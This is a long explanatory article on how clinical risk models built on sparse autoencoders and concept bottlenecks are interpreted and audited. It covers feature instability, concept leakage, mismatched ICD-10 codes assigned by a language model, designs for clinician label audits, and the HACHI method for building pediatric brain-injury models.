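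Mu and Chen don't report how much the residual contributes to the scores. Their own formula could supply an estimate, with $r_t$ in place of a latent's contribution:

$$A_{\text{residual}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle \nabla_t s(x),\, r_t \rangle$$

The screen could then include a row for "unnamed information". The gradient may be inaccurate for such a large piece of the signal, but just one extra rerun per patient would give an exact figure.

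FlatASCEND gives some idea of how much a dictionary can miss. Its autoencoders reproduced almost all the variation in the network's activity at the input, but at layer 6 they missed about 15% in outpatient data and 10% in hospital data. A small share of the variation can hold much of the predictive information. When Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths from the first 48 hours of hospital data, the latents did worse than a simple count of the events in each record (AUROC 0.836 against 0.864).

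Even the part that the dictionary captures is too large to display in full. Discharge notes are long, and in some versions of CAST's dictionary, more than 95% of the latents are active somewhere in a typical note. A trail of ten rows therefore omits thousands of small attributions. A thousand attributions of +0.001 could add up to more than any single row in the woman's trail.

Some contributions correspond to nothing in the patient's chart. One of Yeo and colleagues' concepts, "sustained hemodynamic stability", gives weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, although none of the example patients had the test. The network may be inferring something real from other measurements, but a clinician has no NT-proBNP result to compare it with.

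### Would a second dictionary give the same list?

Sainsbury and colleagues found that 21% of features in FlatASCEND recurred across three random starts at layer 6, and 42% at the input layer. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that 30% of features recurred in a dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B. They also found that TopK autoencoders, one of the types in CAST, depended more on the random start than an older design did. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of the features the network uses.

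A later study is more reassuring. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Deleting stable features damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together they covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, but each run divided that region into different features.

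If clinical models behave like GPT-2, the concepts that most influence a risk score should also be the most likely to recur across random seeds. Mu and Chen used only one seed, so their results can't confirm this for CAST. But they found mobility among the strongest risk-lowering concepts with all three types of autoencoder they tried, which suggests that at least broad themes may recur.

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from Yeo and colleagues, who trained their whole system three times and matched the concepts across the three runs. In 77% of the matched pairs, the concepts shared at least two of their three main clinical variables, against 1.2% by chance. Their activity levels across patients were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.41. Agreement between runs on which concepts mattered most was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and chance was 0.07. When the researchers kept one dictionary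 and retrained only the part that selects concepts for each patient, about 53 of the 64 selections stayed the same, so most of the instability in the list seems to come from the dictionary.

They also compared dictionaries from different prediction models trained on the same records. The concepts again had similar variables, with 78% to 88% of pairs sharing at least two, but agreement on importance fell to between 0.09 and 0.16, close to the chance level of 0.055. The variables in a concept apparently reflect the hospital data, while its importance depends on the particular model. A clinician could therefore see very similar concepts listed for two models that rely on them quite differently. Familiar names are also weak evidence of faithfulness because automatic labelling has produced plausible descriptions even for networks with random weights, according to earlier work cited by Gerasimov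 and colleagues.

The size of the dictionary can also change the list, because a larger dictionary may split a concept into several narrower ones. For example, if kidney failure had an attribution of +0.42 as one latent, splitting it evenly across three latents would produce three rows of +0.14, each ranked below a concept at +0.20. Mu and Chen tried dictionaries of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents and found little difference in AUROC (0.851 to 0.858), so the predictions were stable, but the lists could still have changed.

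### From the 2021 concept directions to newer tests

Several of these problems were already visible in 2021, when Mincu and colleagues at Google tested concept directions on a model that predicts kidney injury. They first checked the method on artificial data, where they knew which hidden factor determined each outcome, and the method identified the correct factor.

Hospital records were harder to test. The direction for acute kidney injury strongly influenced the predictions, but the researchers had deliberately defined it from the outcome as a sanity check. They also tested a more interesting concept, the use of NSAIDs, which are common painkillers that can harm the kidneys. They compared patients who took an NSAID before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury without taking one, and found that the concept had only a small effect on predictions. They couldn't tell whether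 the model gave the drugs little weight or their examples had failed to capture the concept.

Mincu and colleagues found that no classifier could use the network's activity to distinguish men from women better than chance. They warn that this doesn't prove the model ignored sex, since poorly chosen patients or time windows could also hide the signal. Positive results can also be misleading, because the two groups of patients may differ in some way the analyst hasn't noticed, and an analyst who keeps adjusting the examples may eventually get the concept to appear.

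Sparse autoencoders don't require the analyst to choose the concepts, but they have the unstable features and uncertain labels described above. Other researchers continued to choose the concepts themselves and improved the controls. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open language models on discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. They used each note's main diagnosis code as a ready-made label and grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory disease. For each chapter, they found a direction in the network's activity, pushed the activity along it and measured how much the probability that the model would name the correct chapter changed.

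The probability rose in all 11 models, by between 0.001 and 0.078, although for two the confidence interval included zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also pushed the models along random directions of the same size. The true direction worked better for most models, but for two no effect remained after the researchers subtracted the random effect. Further controls used the direction of a wrong chapter and directions built from shuffled labels, which would show whether the procedure finds "concepts" in any set of notes.

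Their most useful result for reading an evidence trail is that, in one model, the correct chapter was about equally easy to detect at layers where intervening on it had very different effects. The swing in the model's answers was 0.283 in the most responsive layers and 0.022 elsewhere. Detecting a concept inside a network therefore shows that the information is present, but showing that the output depends on it requires a separate intervention. These concepts are also much broader than the rows of a trail. Evidence that a model uses a direction for kidney and urinary disease in general would not establish that it uses one for N17.9.

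### When a concept value carries extra information

Concept bottleneck models may not avoid these problems, even though they predict only from the listed concept values, because a value can contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this concept leakage.

A hypothetical model estimates one concept, kidney injury, on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes the logit of the risk of death as −4 + 4 × the concept value. Two patients both have a kidney injury, and one also has advanced cancer. Cancer isn't on the concept list, but it helps predict death, so in training the model learns to give kidney injury a value of 0.95 when cancer is present and 0.60 when it isn't. The predicted risk of death is 45% for the patient with cancer and 17% for the other. A clinician would take the two values as different degrees of certainty about kidney injury, but the difference reflects whether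 the patient has cancer.

Now the clinician confirms the kidney injury in the patient without cancer and changes its value from 0.60 to 1. This correction is accurate, but it raises the patient's predicted risk from 17% to 50% because the model's final step had learned to treat high values as a sign of cancer.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses "task leakage" for cases where a concept value reveals more about the outcome than the true concept does, and "inter-concept leakage" for cases where the extra information is about another concept. A model can predict concepts accurately and still have either kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists a too-small concept layer as one suspected cause of leakage, because it leads the network to pack other information into the values it has.

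*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concept values. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy at most and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is six percentage points. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for real patients. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore built artificial datasets, including one of cartoon robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule, so that researchers can tell a fault in a model from a fault in the data.

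Many newer models deliberately let in extra information through a side channel alongside the concepts, because clinical concept lists are rarely complete and the models are less accurate without it. CAST's residual serves a similar purpose. Some researchers had argued that this is harmless under two conditions: the side channel holds everything relevant that the concepts lack, and information about each listed concept stays in that concept's own value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that correcting a wrong concept can still increase the average error by any amount, even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first.

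Partial corrections are a particular concern because a clinician may fix only one or two concepts out of hundreds. An existing remedy trains the model to predict well once a user has corrected every concept, but it didn't reliably stop partial corrections from making predictions worse. When training also penalized the model each time one more correction increased its error, this harm became much rarer and smaller, with no loss of accuracy. A hospital can test for the harm before use if it has records of past patients with known concept values and outcomes. It corrects the concepts a few at a time and checks whether the predictions improve.

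### Dependence on a concept is not evidence about the patient

The invented woman's "palliative care" row would easily pass a removal test, even though her husband received the care, not her. A more accurate test would measure the model's reliance on that row more precisely, but it would not show that the history was the wrong person's.

CAST gives a real example of a dependence that is hard to justify medically. Mu and Chen averaged each latent's attribution over the test patients in whom the latent was active. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, the concept that raised the predicted risk of death most was a soft abdomen on examination (+0.21), ahead of palliative care (+0.18), even though a soft abdomen is a normal finding. The latent may respond to something other than its label, or the model may have learned from a habit of the doctors who wrote the notes. The attribution helps developers choose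 which concept to investigate, but they need to read the notes to find out which explanation is right.

A removal test also cannot show that a concept causes a disease, because it changes the model, not the patient. Evidence about disease has to come from patients. *Glyph* tested 4,285 sparse features from scans, radiology reports and laboratory results against 141 diagnoses made one to four years later. Of the 604,185 possible pairs, 4,463 passed a strict statistical threshold, and 74% of those were replicated at a second site. Adjusting for measured confounders weakened associations that merely reflected general illness, but the remaining results are still associations. For example, some of the features respond to tubes and drains, which may well predict later illness, but removing a drain would not prevent it.

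## Audits of concept labels and diagnosis codes

A clinician can check a concept label without access to the model by seeing whether the concept's description, its diagnosis code and the text that activates it match. Mu and Chen list 12 influential latents from CAST, each with Gemini's description, an average attribution and a short sample passage. Nine also have ICD-10-CM codes.

### Comparing CAST's descriptions, codes and passages

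The table lists seven of the coded entries next to the official titles of their codes, slightly shortened. COPD stands for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and myasthenia gravis is an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles.

| Average attribution | Gemini's description | Codes and official titles | Sample passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.21 | "Soft" abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | R19.1, abnormal bowel sounds | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" |
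| +0.18 | Palliative-care services | Z51.5, encounter for palliative care | "second round of palliative chemo" |
| +0.15 | Worsening or new symptoms | J44.1, COPD with acute exacerbation; G70.01, myasthenia gravis with acute exacerbation | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, drainage" |
| +0.12 | Lung disease, particularly lung cancer | I27.23, pulmonary hypertension due to lung disease; J60–J70, lung diseases due to external agents | "lung sounds very diminished" |
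| −0.19 | Independent walking | R26.89, other abnormalities of gait and mobility; M62.3, immobility syndrome | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" |
| −0.12 | Presence or absence of major procedures | Y83 and Y83.8, surgery as the cause of a later complication | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" |
| −0.11 | Intact bodily systems, particularly cognition | R41.82, altered mental status | "attention / concentration : grossly intact" |

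In the first row, "nt" and "nd" mean that the abdomen is not tender and not distended. The code's official entry, CMS and NCHS's *R19.1* (2026), is titled "Abnormal bowel sounds", the opposite of Gemini's description. The codes for independent walking and intact attention also mean the opposite of their passages, as does the code for a second "grossly intact" latent that the table leaves out. In total, four of the nine coded entries have reversed codes.

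These reversed codes would affect a clinician's judgement in different ways. "Abnormal bowel sounds, +0.21" looks reasonable beside a high risk of death, because the bowel may be blocked or have stopped working. The clinician would have no reason to suspect that the model had raised the risk because of a normal examination. "Altered mental status, −0.11" looks wrong, because confusion in a patient leaving hospital is a bad sign. The code would lead the clinician to distrust the model, even though the model may have sensibly lowered the risk of a patient who could concentrate.

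The third row shows how a label can become more clinical from one summary to the next. The sample passage reads like standard discharge advice on when to call the doctor, which patients receive whether or not they have any of the symptoms. Gemini described the latent as worsening or new symptoms and assigned codes for two unrelated diseases. Both codes have "exacerbation" in their official titles, so a search for that word or a similar one probably produced them. In the main text of the paper, Mu and Chen drop the second code, list the latent as "COPD exacerbation", and cite it as one of the clinically plausible factors that raise predicted mortality. Their list also omits the soft abdomen, which has the largest positive attribution.

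Other entries can't be judged right or wrong without more context. Palliative chemotherapy aims to control symptoms or slow a cancer, and a patient can have it without seeing a palliative care team. A latent described as clinical improvement has a passage about an "area on buttocks" that has improved since admission. This may be a healing pressure sore. Pressure sores are common in frail patients who can't get out of bed, which could explain why the latent raises the predicted risk, by 0.09 on average, rather than lowers it.

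The surgical entry is a section heading. *MedicalBench* quotes the same heading from another MIMIC-IV note, where it is followed by the name of a spinal procedure. The latent may be an artifact, since the heading recurs across notes and CAST's artifact subtraction removed a similar latent for the headings "response" and "plan". However, the encoder reads words in context, so the latent could respond differently when the next word is "none" than when it is the name of an operation. An auditor could check by comparing the latent's activity in the two kinds of note. If the activity is the same, the latent is an artifact that CAST did not remove.

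Three mobility latents have the same sample passage, "activity status : ambulatory - independent", which appears to be a field in the hospital's discharge form. The field contains clinical information that a doctor would want the model to use. But at a hospital whose form is worded differently, the latents might not activate for patients who can walk independently.

Comparing Mu and Chen's table with the code list reveals these mismatches, which they don't discuss. But one short passage may not be typical of a latent, and an average attribution can hide large differences between patients. If a latent adds 0.3 to the score of half the patients in whom it is active and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, its average attribution is zero. The table justifies an audit of CAST's labels, but it can't be used to calculate their error rate.

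### Why a search of real codes returns the wrong one

Restricting Gemini to real codes doesn't ensure that a suitable one exists. ICD-10-CM is mainly a list of diseases, injuries and abnormal findings. Codes beginning with R cover symptoms, signs and abnormal findings, so searching them for bowel sounds can return only abnormal ones. A normal abdomen should get no code. Gemini sometimes assigned none, leaving two of the three walking latents uncoded, but it gave the third both "abnormalities of gait" and "immobility syndrome".

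Some of the codes are also too general for a hospital to use on a claim. R19.1 is a heading, and the more detailed code for unspecified abnormal bowel sounds is *R19.15* (CMS and NCHS, 2026). J60–J70 is a block of codes for lung damage from dusts, fumes and other outside agents. It doesn't include lung cancer, which Gemini's description emphasizes.

Shared words also cause false matches in searches of diagnosis codes. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) searched code titles for diagnoses that could stand in for missing laboratory results. The clinicians' search term "diabetes" matched diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance unrelated to blood sugar, and codes for a family history of diabetes. Software that looks only for the word keeps these matches, which a person reading the titles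 would remove in seconds.

### Agreement between runs is not accuracy

The main evidence for CAST's labels is that Gemini gave similar answers when Mu and Chen ran it three times. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. In one version of CAST, which uses ClinicalBERT, layer 11 and TopK, all three runs agreed on whether a latent was mortality-related for 87.5% of latents. For the other 12.5%, only two runs agreed, so one of the three pairs matched. $P_o$ is therefore 0.875 + 0.125/3 = 0.917. Gemini labels about 79% of these latents mortality-related, so two runs that assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), which gives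 $P_e$. Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.75, which matches the published figure.

This kappa is calculated only from Gemini's answers, so it can't show whether they are correct. Suppose Gemini labels the same 79 of 100 latents mortality-related in every run, but clinicians would choose only 40 of those 79 and none of the other 21. Kappa would be 1 even though 39 of Gemini's labels were wrong.

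Across all versions of CAST, kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 for the mortality question and from 0.75 to 0.81 for whether a latent is an artifact. Both are yes-or-no questions. Mu and Chen report no agreement figure for the descriptions or the ICD codes, which are the parts a clinician reads. Even a high kappa for the codes would not show that they are correct, since Gemini could code the soft abdomen as "abnormal bowel sounds" every time.

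Repeated runs help only with mistakes that vary from run to run. If each run wrongly labeled a clinical latent an artifact 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. But the runs share one model, one prompt and the same ten passages, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. All three runs agreed on only 44% to 51% of the latents that at least one run labeled an artifact, so the unanimity rule left about half of these possible artifacts in the model.

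A harder automated test checks whether a label lets someone predict where the latent is active. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a system for predicting clinical trial results, one language model labels a latent, and a second, given only the label, tries to pick out the passages in which the latent is active. The label passes if the correlation between the second model's choices and the correct answers is at least 0.7. The label "COPD exacerbation" for CAST's latent 6730 would probably fail if most of the latent's passages are about fever and wound drainage. *Glyph* runs a similar test on 40 patients from data that was not used to write the concept's description. The concept is strongly active in 20 of them and not in the other 20. The software shuffles the patients and asks a language model to sort them into the two groups.

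Developers could use the same tests for codes by giving the second model the official code title instead of the description. If given "Abnormal bowel sounds", the model would look for the wrong passages. A label can still pass when the latent means something else at lower strengths, because the standard version of the tests in *SAE-Audit* uses the passages in which the latent is most active. Two language models can also misread medical shorthand in the same way, so *SAE-Audit* also compares latents with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, that experts had marked in trial documents.

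### A well-chosen code can still be wrong for the patient

Even after an audit has corrected every code in the dictionary, the codes displayed for a patient can still be false. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that predicts future diagnosis codes, distinguishes between confirming what a code means, which a code dictionary can do, and connecting the code to the patient, which requires the patient's record.

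*MedicalBench* shows how hard this second step can be. Its 823 examples each pair a hospital discharge summary with a candidate concept, which is a diagnosis or procedure. Medically trained annotators found that the summary supported the concept in 352 pairs and didn't in 471. The best language models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had an F1 of 0.62. The older GPT-5 missed 177 of the 352 supported concepts and accepted 102 of the 471 unsupported ones.

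The benchmark's developers picked difficult pairs, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary coding. For supported concepts, they used codes that hospital coders had assigned but that two language models had both judged unrelated to the note. For unsupported ones, they included near misses such as obesity and a body mass index of 30 to 39, which ICD-10-CM places in different categories. Newer models may also do better. The individual mistakes matter more here than the rates, because they show what a false row in an evidence trail could look like.

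In one case the concept was "old myocardial infarction", meaning a past heart attack. The note described a patient with current chest pain. The doctors had written that a new heart attack was possible but unlikely, and nothing in the note pointed to an old one. GPT-5 accepted the concept and cited the words "myocardial infarction" from the note. A clinician who saw only the code and the quoted phrase would probably accept it too. The surrounding sentence is enough to reveal the error, so an evidence trail should show whole sentences.

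GPT-5 also wrongly rejected some concepts because no single sentence in the note contained the evidence. It rejected "kidney failure" for a patient whose note never used the term. The experts inferred it from three drugs, including calcium acetate, which dialysis patients take to control phosphate. In another note, the evidence for a biopsy of a vertebra was in two places 1,446 tokens apart. GPT-5's F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.72 when its prompt explained how such evidence supported a concept.

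A quoted passage is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) studied software that assigns codes to hospital notes and highlights the words behind each code. It compared these highlights with the text that professional coders had marked as justification. The best model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of 586 test cases, but a token can be just a fragment of a word, such as "pirin" from "aspirin". Even the professional coders had marked "in the distant past" as evidence of former smoking without including the word "smoked".

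The model predicted the right code in only 374 of the 586 cases. For the rest, Beckh and colleagues examined which words the software would have highlighted for the correct code that the model missed. They couldn't evaluate the words highlighted for wrong codes that the model did predict, because the human coders had marked evidence only for the codes they assigned. The 80% figure therefore doesn't cover the error that a clinician reading the highlighted evidence most needs to know about.

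### Billing codes are a weak answer key

Hospitals hold millions of diagnosis codes, so auditors can compare an evidence trail with the patient's billing codes. This comparison can flag rows for review, but it can't settle whether the patient had the disease.

Doctors leave a lot out of the notes that coders work from. *MedicalBench* cites earlier research in which more than half of patients may have met the criteria for obesity, but few had it on their problem list. Conversely, under US rules for hospital inpatients, coders have long recorded a diagnosis as established even if the doctor still calls it "probable" or "suspected" at discharge. The main diagnosis and the other codes together also determine the hospital's payment.

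Two competent teams can code the same notes differently. In the data that Beckh and colleagues used, two teams of professional coders had both coded 118 of the notes, but they agreed on only 331 codes, a small minority of all those they assigned. They differed partly because they followed different coding rules, and because one team marked all the evidence it could find while the other marked only enough to justify each code. Both teams could therefore be right by their own rules, so an auditor has two different sets of reference answers for the same patient.

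Chart review by clinicians is slower, but it checks whether a label or code matches the patient's record. In a study by Lotspeich and colleagues, four trained reviewers took 100 hours to check 11,472 values in the records of 100 patients.

### What happened when experts checked

Few clinical concept models have had their concepts checked against expert judgement. One exception is a concept bottleneck model for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to recognise or code. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 to extract eight concepts from the notes of 1,953 intensive-care patients. Adding these concepts raised the model's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79. They then compared three of the eight concepts with expert labels and called full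 validation infeasible.

| Concept | Patients who had it | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.8% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Cardiac failure | 34.4% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pancreatitis | 2.7% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

Recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flagged. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the condition, and it matters more to a clinician who sees the concept on a screen. Of the three concepts, pancreatitis has the highest accuracy but the lowest precision. In 1,000 patients, about 27 would have pancreatitis and the software would find 26 of them, but it would also flag about 82 patients who didn't have it, so about three out of four "pancreatitis" rows would be false. Accuracy is almost uninformative for a concept this rare, because software that never flagged anyone would be right 97% of the time.

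The extraction method probably explains some of the false alarms. The software splits each record into chunks, queries Llama on each one, and marks the concept as present if any answer is yes. Longer records are therefore more likely to produce a false alarm. If Llama gave a false yes for 5% of chunks, independently, a five-chunk record would have a 23% chance of a false alarm. Narain and colleagues stress the high recall and describe the extra pancreatitis cases as marginal. Such errors may be acceptable in a model that combines many signals, but the label would be a poor basis for telling a doctor that a particular patient has pancreatitis.

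Lotspeich and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest search terms for diagnoses that imply an unhealthy value for a missing test result. The terms matched 275 codes in their patients' records. Two clinicians reviewed the codes independently, and at least one of them endorsed 243 (88%).

Requiring endorsement from at least one of two clinicians is a lenient standard. If each independently rejected 10% of codes, 99% of codes would still be endorsed by at least one clinician, but only 81% by both. The clinicians were also judging whether a diagnosis usually implies an abnormal test, which is easier than judging whether a latent means what its label says. Their approval didn't establish whether the test would be abnormal in a particular patient. For C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, the approved codes filled in a missing value for 28 of the 100 patients whose charts were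 reviewed, while the reviewers, who could see the context, filled in only 10.

Yeo and colleagues' labels are the closest to CAST's. Four hospital clinicians with at least ten years' experience scored 30 of them from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Each clinician's average was between 4.07 and 4.40, and nobody gave any label a 1. But six of the 30 labels got a score of 2 or lower, meaning misleading or worse, from at least one clinician. Agreement between pairs of clinicians was weak, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.47. Kappas between Gemini's runs in CAST were much higher, but those runs all came from the same model.

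The clinicians' disagreements were often about labels that were more specific than the data supported. "Cardiogenic shock" means that the heart is pumping too little blood, but the latent's main measurements couldn't distinguish this from other kinds of shock, so "shock" would have been a safer label. Showing the clinicians the proposed label along with the data may have raised the scores, because it is easier to agree with a label than to come up with it unaided.

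### Designing a label audit

In a better design, two clinicians independently label each latent before they see the machine's label. They read a set of passages, describe what the passages have in common, and choose a code or record that none fits. They also don't see the latent's attribution, because someone who knows that the latent raises predicted mortality will tend to look for a disease. A third person then compares the two descriptions with the machine's label, and the clinicians discuss any differences.

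The passages need enough surrounding text to show whether the finding is present, denied, historical or about somebody else, such as the patient's husband. For each latent, 20 passages from 20 patients would be a reasonable sample, drawn from weak as well as strong activations. The auditor also needs some passages that match the label but don't activate the latent. If a latent labelled "soft abdomen" doesn't activate on half the descriptions of soft abdomens in the data, the label is too broad.

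Sampling should reflect influence. Most of CAST's latents barely affect any prediction, and a plain random sample would spend most of the clinicians' time on them. The audit can instead draw each latent with a probability equal to its share of all attributions in the test set:

$$w_j = \frac{\sum_x |A_j(x)|}{\sum_k \sum_x |A_k(x)|}$$

$A_j(x)$ is the attribution of latent $j$ for patient $x$, and the bars remove the sign so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The share of wrong labels in this sample estimates how much of the model's named influence is mislabeled. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, for example, 100 might carry 80% of the influence and have a 20% error rate, while the other 900 have a 2% error rate. Only 3.8% of all labels would then be wrong, but about 16% of the influence would be mislabeled. Clinicians will see errors at a rate much closer to 16%.

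The number of labels to check depends on how small an error rate the hospital wants to rule out. If each draw has probability $p$ of turning up a wrong label, the chance of finding none in 300 draws is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so an audit of 300 that finds no errors puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at about 1%. When the audit does find errors, the usual exact method gives both a lower and an upper limit.

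| Labels checked | Errors found | 95% limits on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | up to 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | up to 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | up to 1.0% |
| 30 | 6 | 7.7% to 38.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 300 | 15 | 2.8% to 8.1% |

A hospital that finds 5 errors in 100 labels can't tell whether the true rate is about 2% or about 11%. The row with 6 errors in 30 comes from the study by Yeo and colleagues and counts every label that a clinician scored 2 or lower as an error. At ten minutes a label, 300 labels would take each clinician 50 hours, which is reasonable for a model that will score thousands of patients. The limits account only for chance in the choice of labels, not for mistakes that both clinicians make. They also apply to only one dictionary, so a developer who retrains the autoencoder needs a new audit.

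Even when the average error rate is low, a prominent label can be seriously wrong. Clinicians should therefore review all of the most influential labels, perhaps the top 100, and use the random sample for the rest. They should decide beforehand what counts as an error. A label that is slightly too narrow does less harm than a code with the opposite meaning, so they should report these two kinds of error separately.

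The latents that CAST subtracts need review too, because no clinician will see them in an evidence trail. One of Mu and Chen's examples is a latent for anonymised names, whose sample passage ends with the word "spoke". Gemini describes the pattern as "Dr. X spoke with". Doctors probably speak with families more often when a patient is dying, so this latent may carry a clinical signal as well as the name. Another latent responds to phrases that refer the reader elsewhere, and its passage reports that something is "unchanged from admission", which could be a clinical finding. Gemini describes a third as punctuation or a fragment of computer code, but its passage has "asking app questions" followed by "a ;" and "p ;", which looks more like a nurse's shorthand for an assessment and a plan.

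Clinicians could review these latents without knowing which ones CAST had removed. The auditor would mix the removed latents with others and ask the clinicians whether each one's passages reveal anything about the patient's condition. If the passages for any removed latents do, the developer can retrain the model with those latents left in and compare its predictions with the original model's, overall and by patient group.

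## Clinicians reviewing concepts while a model is built

By the time clinicians audit a finished model's labels, the developers have already chosen the patients, the outcome and the training method, and a fault in any of these may force them to start again. Feng and colleagues instead had clinicians review the concepts several times during development. In their method, HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), an AI agent proposes concepts and a small team of clinicians and data scientists critiques them. The researchers tried it at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for predicting brain injury in children after a blow to the head and kidney injury in adults after general surgery.

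HACHI produces small concept bottleneck models, with five concepts for brain injury and ten for kidney injury. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about a patient's notes, such as whether they mention a headache. Every "yes" adds a fixed number, the concept's coefficient, to the logit.

### How a round works

The agent is a language model that can also run statistical software. In each round it works as follows:

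1. It extracts short key phrases from every note and fits a regression to find the phrases most associated with the outcome.
2. It uses these phrases and its own medical knowledge to write a starting set of questions.
3. It answers each question for each patient and fits a model to the answers.
4. It takes the questions one at a time and looks for phrases that predict what the other questions miss. It writes replacement questions from those phrases and keeps the best one if it raises the AUROC on validation data.

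The team then reviews the results on a web page that shows the concepts, the agent's answers for each patient, the patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, and the model's performance on held-out data. Clinicians and data scientists discuss what looks wrong, and the data scientists change the agent's instructions, the data or the code. Each review took one to two hours, and UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours per model.

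A clinician can use the finished model without any AI by answering its questions at the bedside, and can easily see whether the score depended on a concept. In the final brain-injury model, a child with a known head injury who lost consciousness, is confused, has a headache and can't walk normally gets 2.64 points. A child with a known head injury, a normal gait and none of the other signs gets −0.14. The difference of 2.78 means the model gives the first child about 16 times the odds of a brain injury.

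Feng and colleagues describe the concepts as strictly yes or no, but in an example prompt in their preprint they ask the agent for a number from 0 to 1 and show 0.5 as a possible answer. Fractional answers can leak information about other concepts, which could make the model less transparent, so a hospital using the method should round them before fitting the model.

### Brain injury in children

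A CT scan can find a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors try to scan only the children who need it. The usual guide is PECARN, a short rule based on signs such as confusion, loss of consciousness and swelling of the scalp. Feng and colleagues wanted a rule of similar length that would lead to fewer scans of uninjured children.

The researchers used notes on 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, from two emergency departments, in Oakland and Mission Bay. The team had one pediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. To keep scan results out of the data, they used only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes and the triage and nursing notes written before any CT scan.

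| Round | Concepts (coefficients) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness (2.70), brain bleed (1.74), neurological event (1.58), note mentions Glasgow Coma Scale (1.23), seizure-free (1.10) | 0.92; 0.88 on cleaned data |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness (3.46), normal Glasgow Coma Scale and age 2 or over (1.50), convulsions (1.04), altered mental status (0.82), intact cranial nerves (−0.65) | 0.90 |
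| 3 | Loss of consciousness (4.34), history of mild brain injury (1.41), swelling at the back of the head (1.21), vision changes (1.07), intact memory (−0.53) | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness (1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08), walking normally (−0.22) | 0.91 |

In round 1, the high AUROC surprised the team, and two concepts helped explain it. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so the model was apparently using the result of the test it was meant to guide. The team checked the records and found that half of the patients concerned had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan. Others had scan results in notes timestamped before the scan, which can happen when a doctor opens a note when the patient arrives and finishes it later.

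The other suspicious concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness. This concept records whether the doctor wrote about the scale, regardless of the child's score. The team told the agent to begin every question with "Does the note mention the patient having". They also removed children with an earlier diagnosis or visible scan results, which left 304 cases.

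The round 1 model had an AUROC of 0.92 on the original set of patients and 0.88 on the cleaned set, so the leak had inflated its AUROC by about 0.04. Adding the new concepts in round 2 raised AUROC on the cleaned set by about 0.02, to 0.90.

In round 2, a normal Glasgow Coma Scale score raised the predicted risk, which makes no clinical sense. The new wording may not have solved the old problem. A note that records a normal score gets a "yes" and a note with no score gets a "no", so the answer still partly depends on whether the doctor wrote the score down. Doctors may be more likely to record a score when they are worried about a child. In response, the data scientists allowed the agent to select a concept only if its coefficient had the sign that a language model predicted.

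By round 3, all the signs looked right. The team then calculated the AUROC for each campus and got 0.93 for Oakland but only 0.71 for Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three times as many patients as Mission Bay. It is a trauma referral center that receives more serious cases, and loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children much better there than at Mission Bay.

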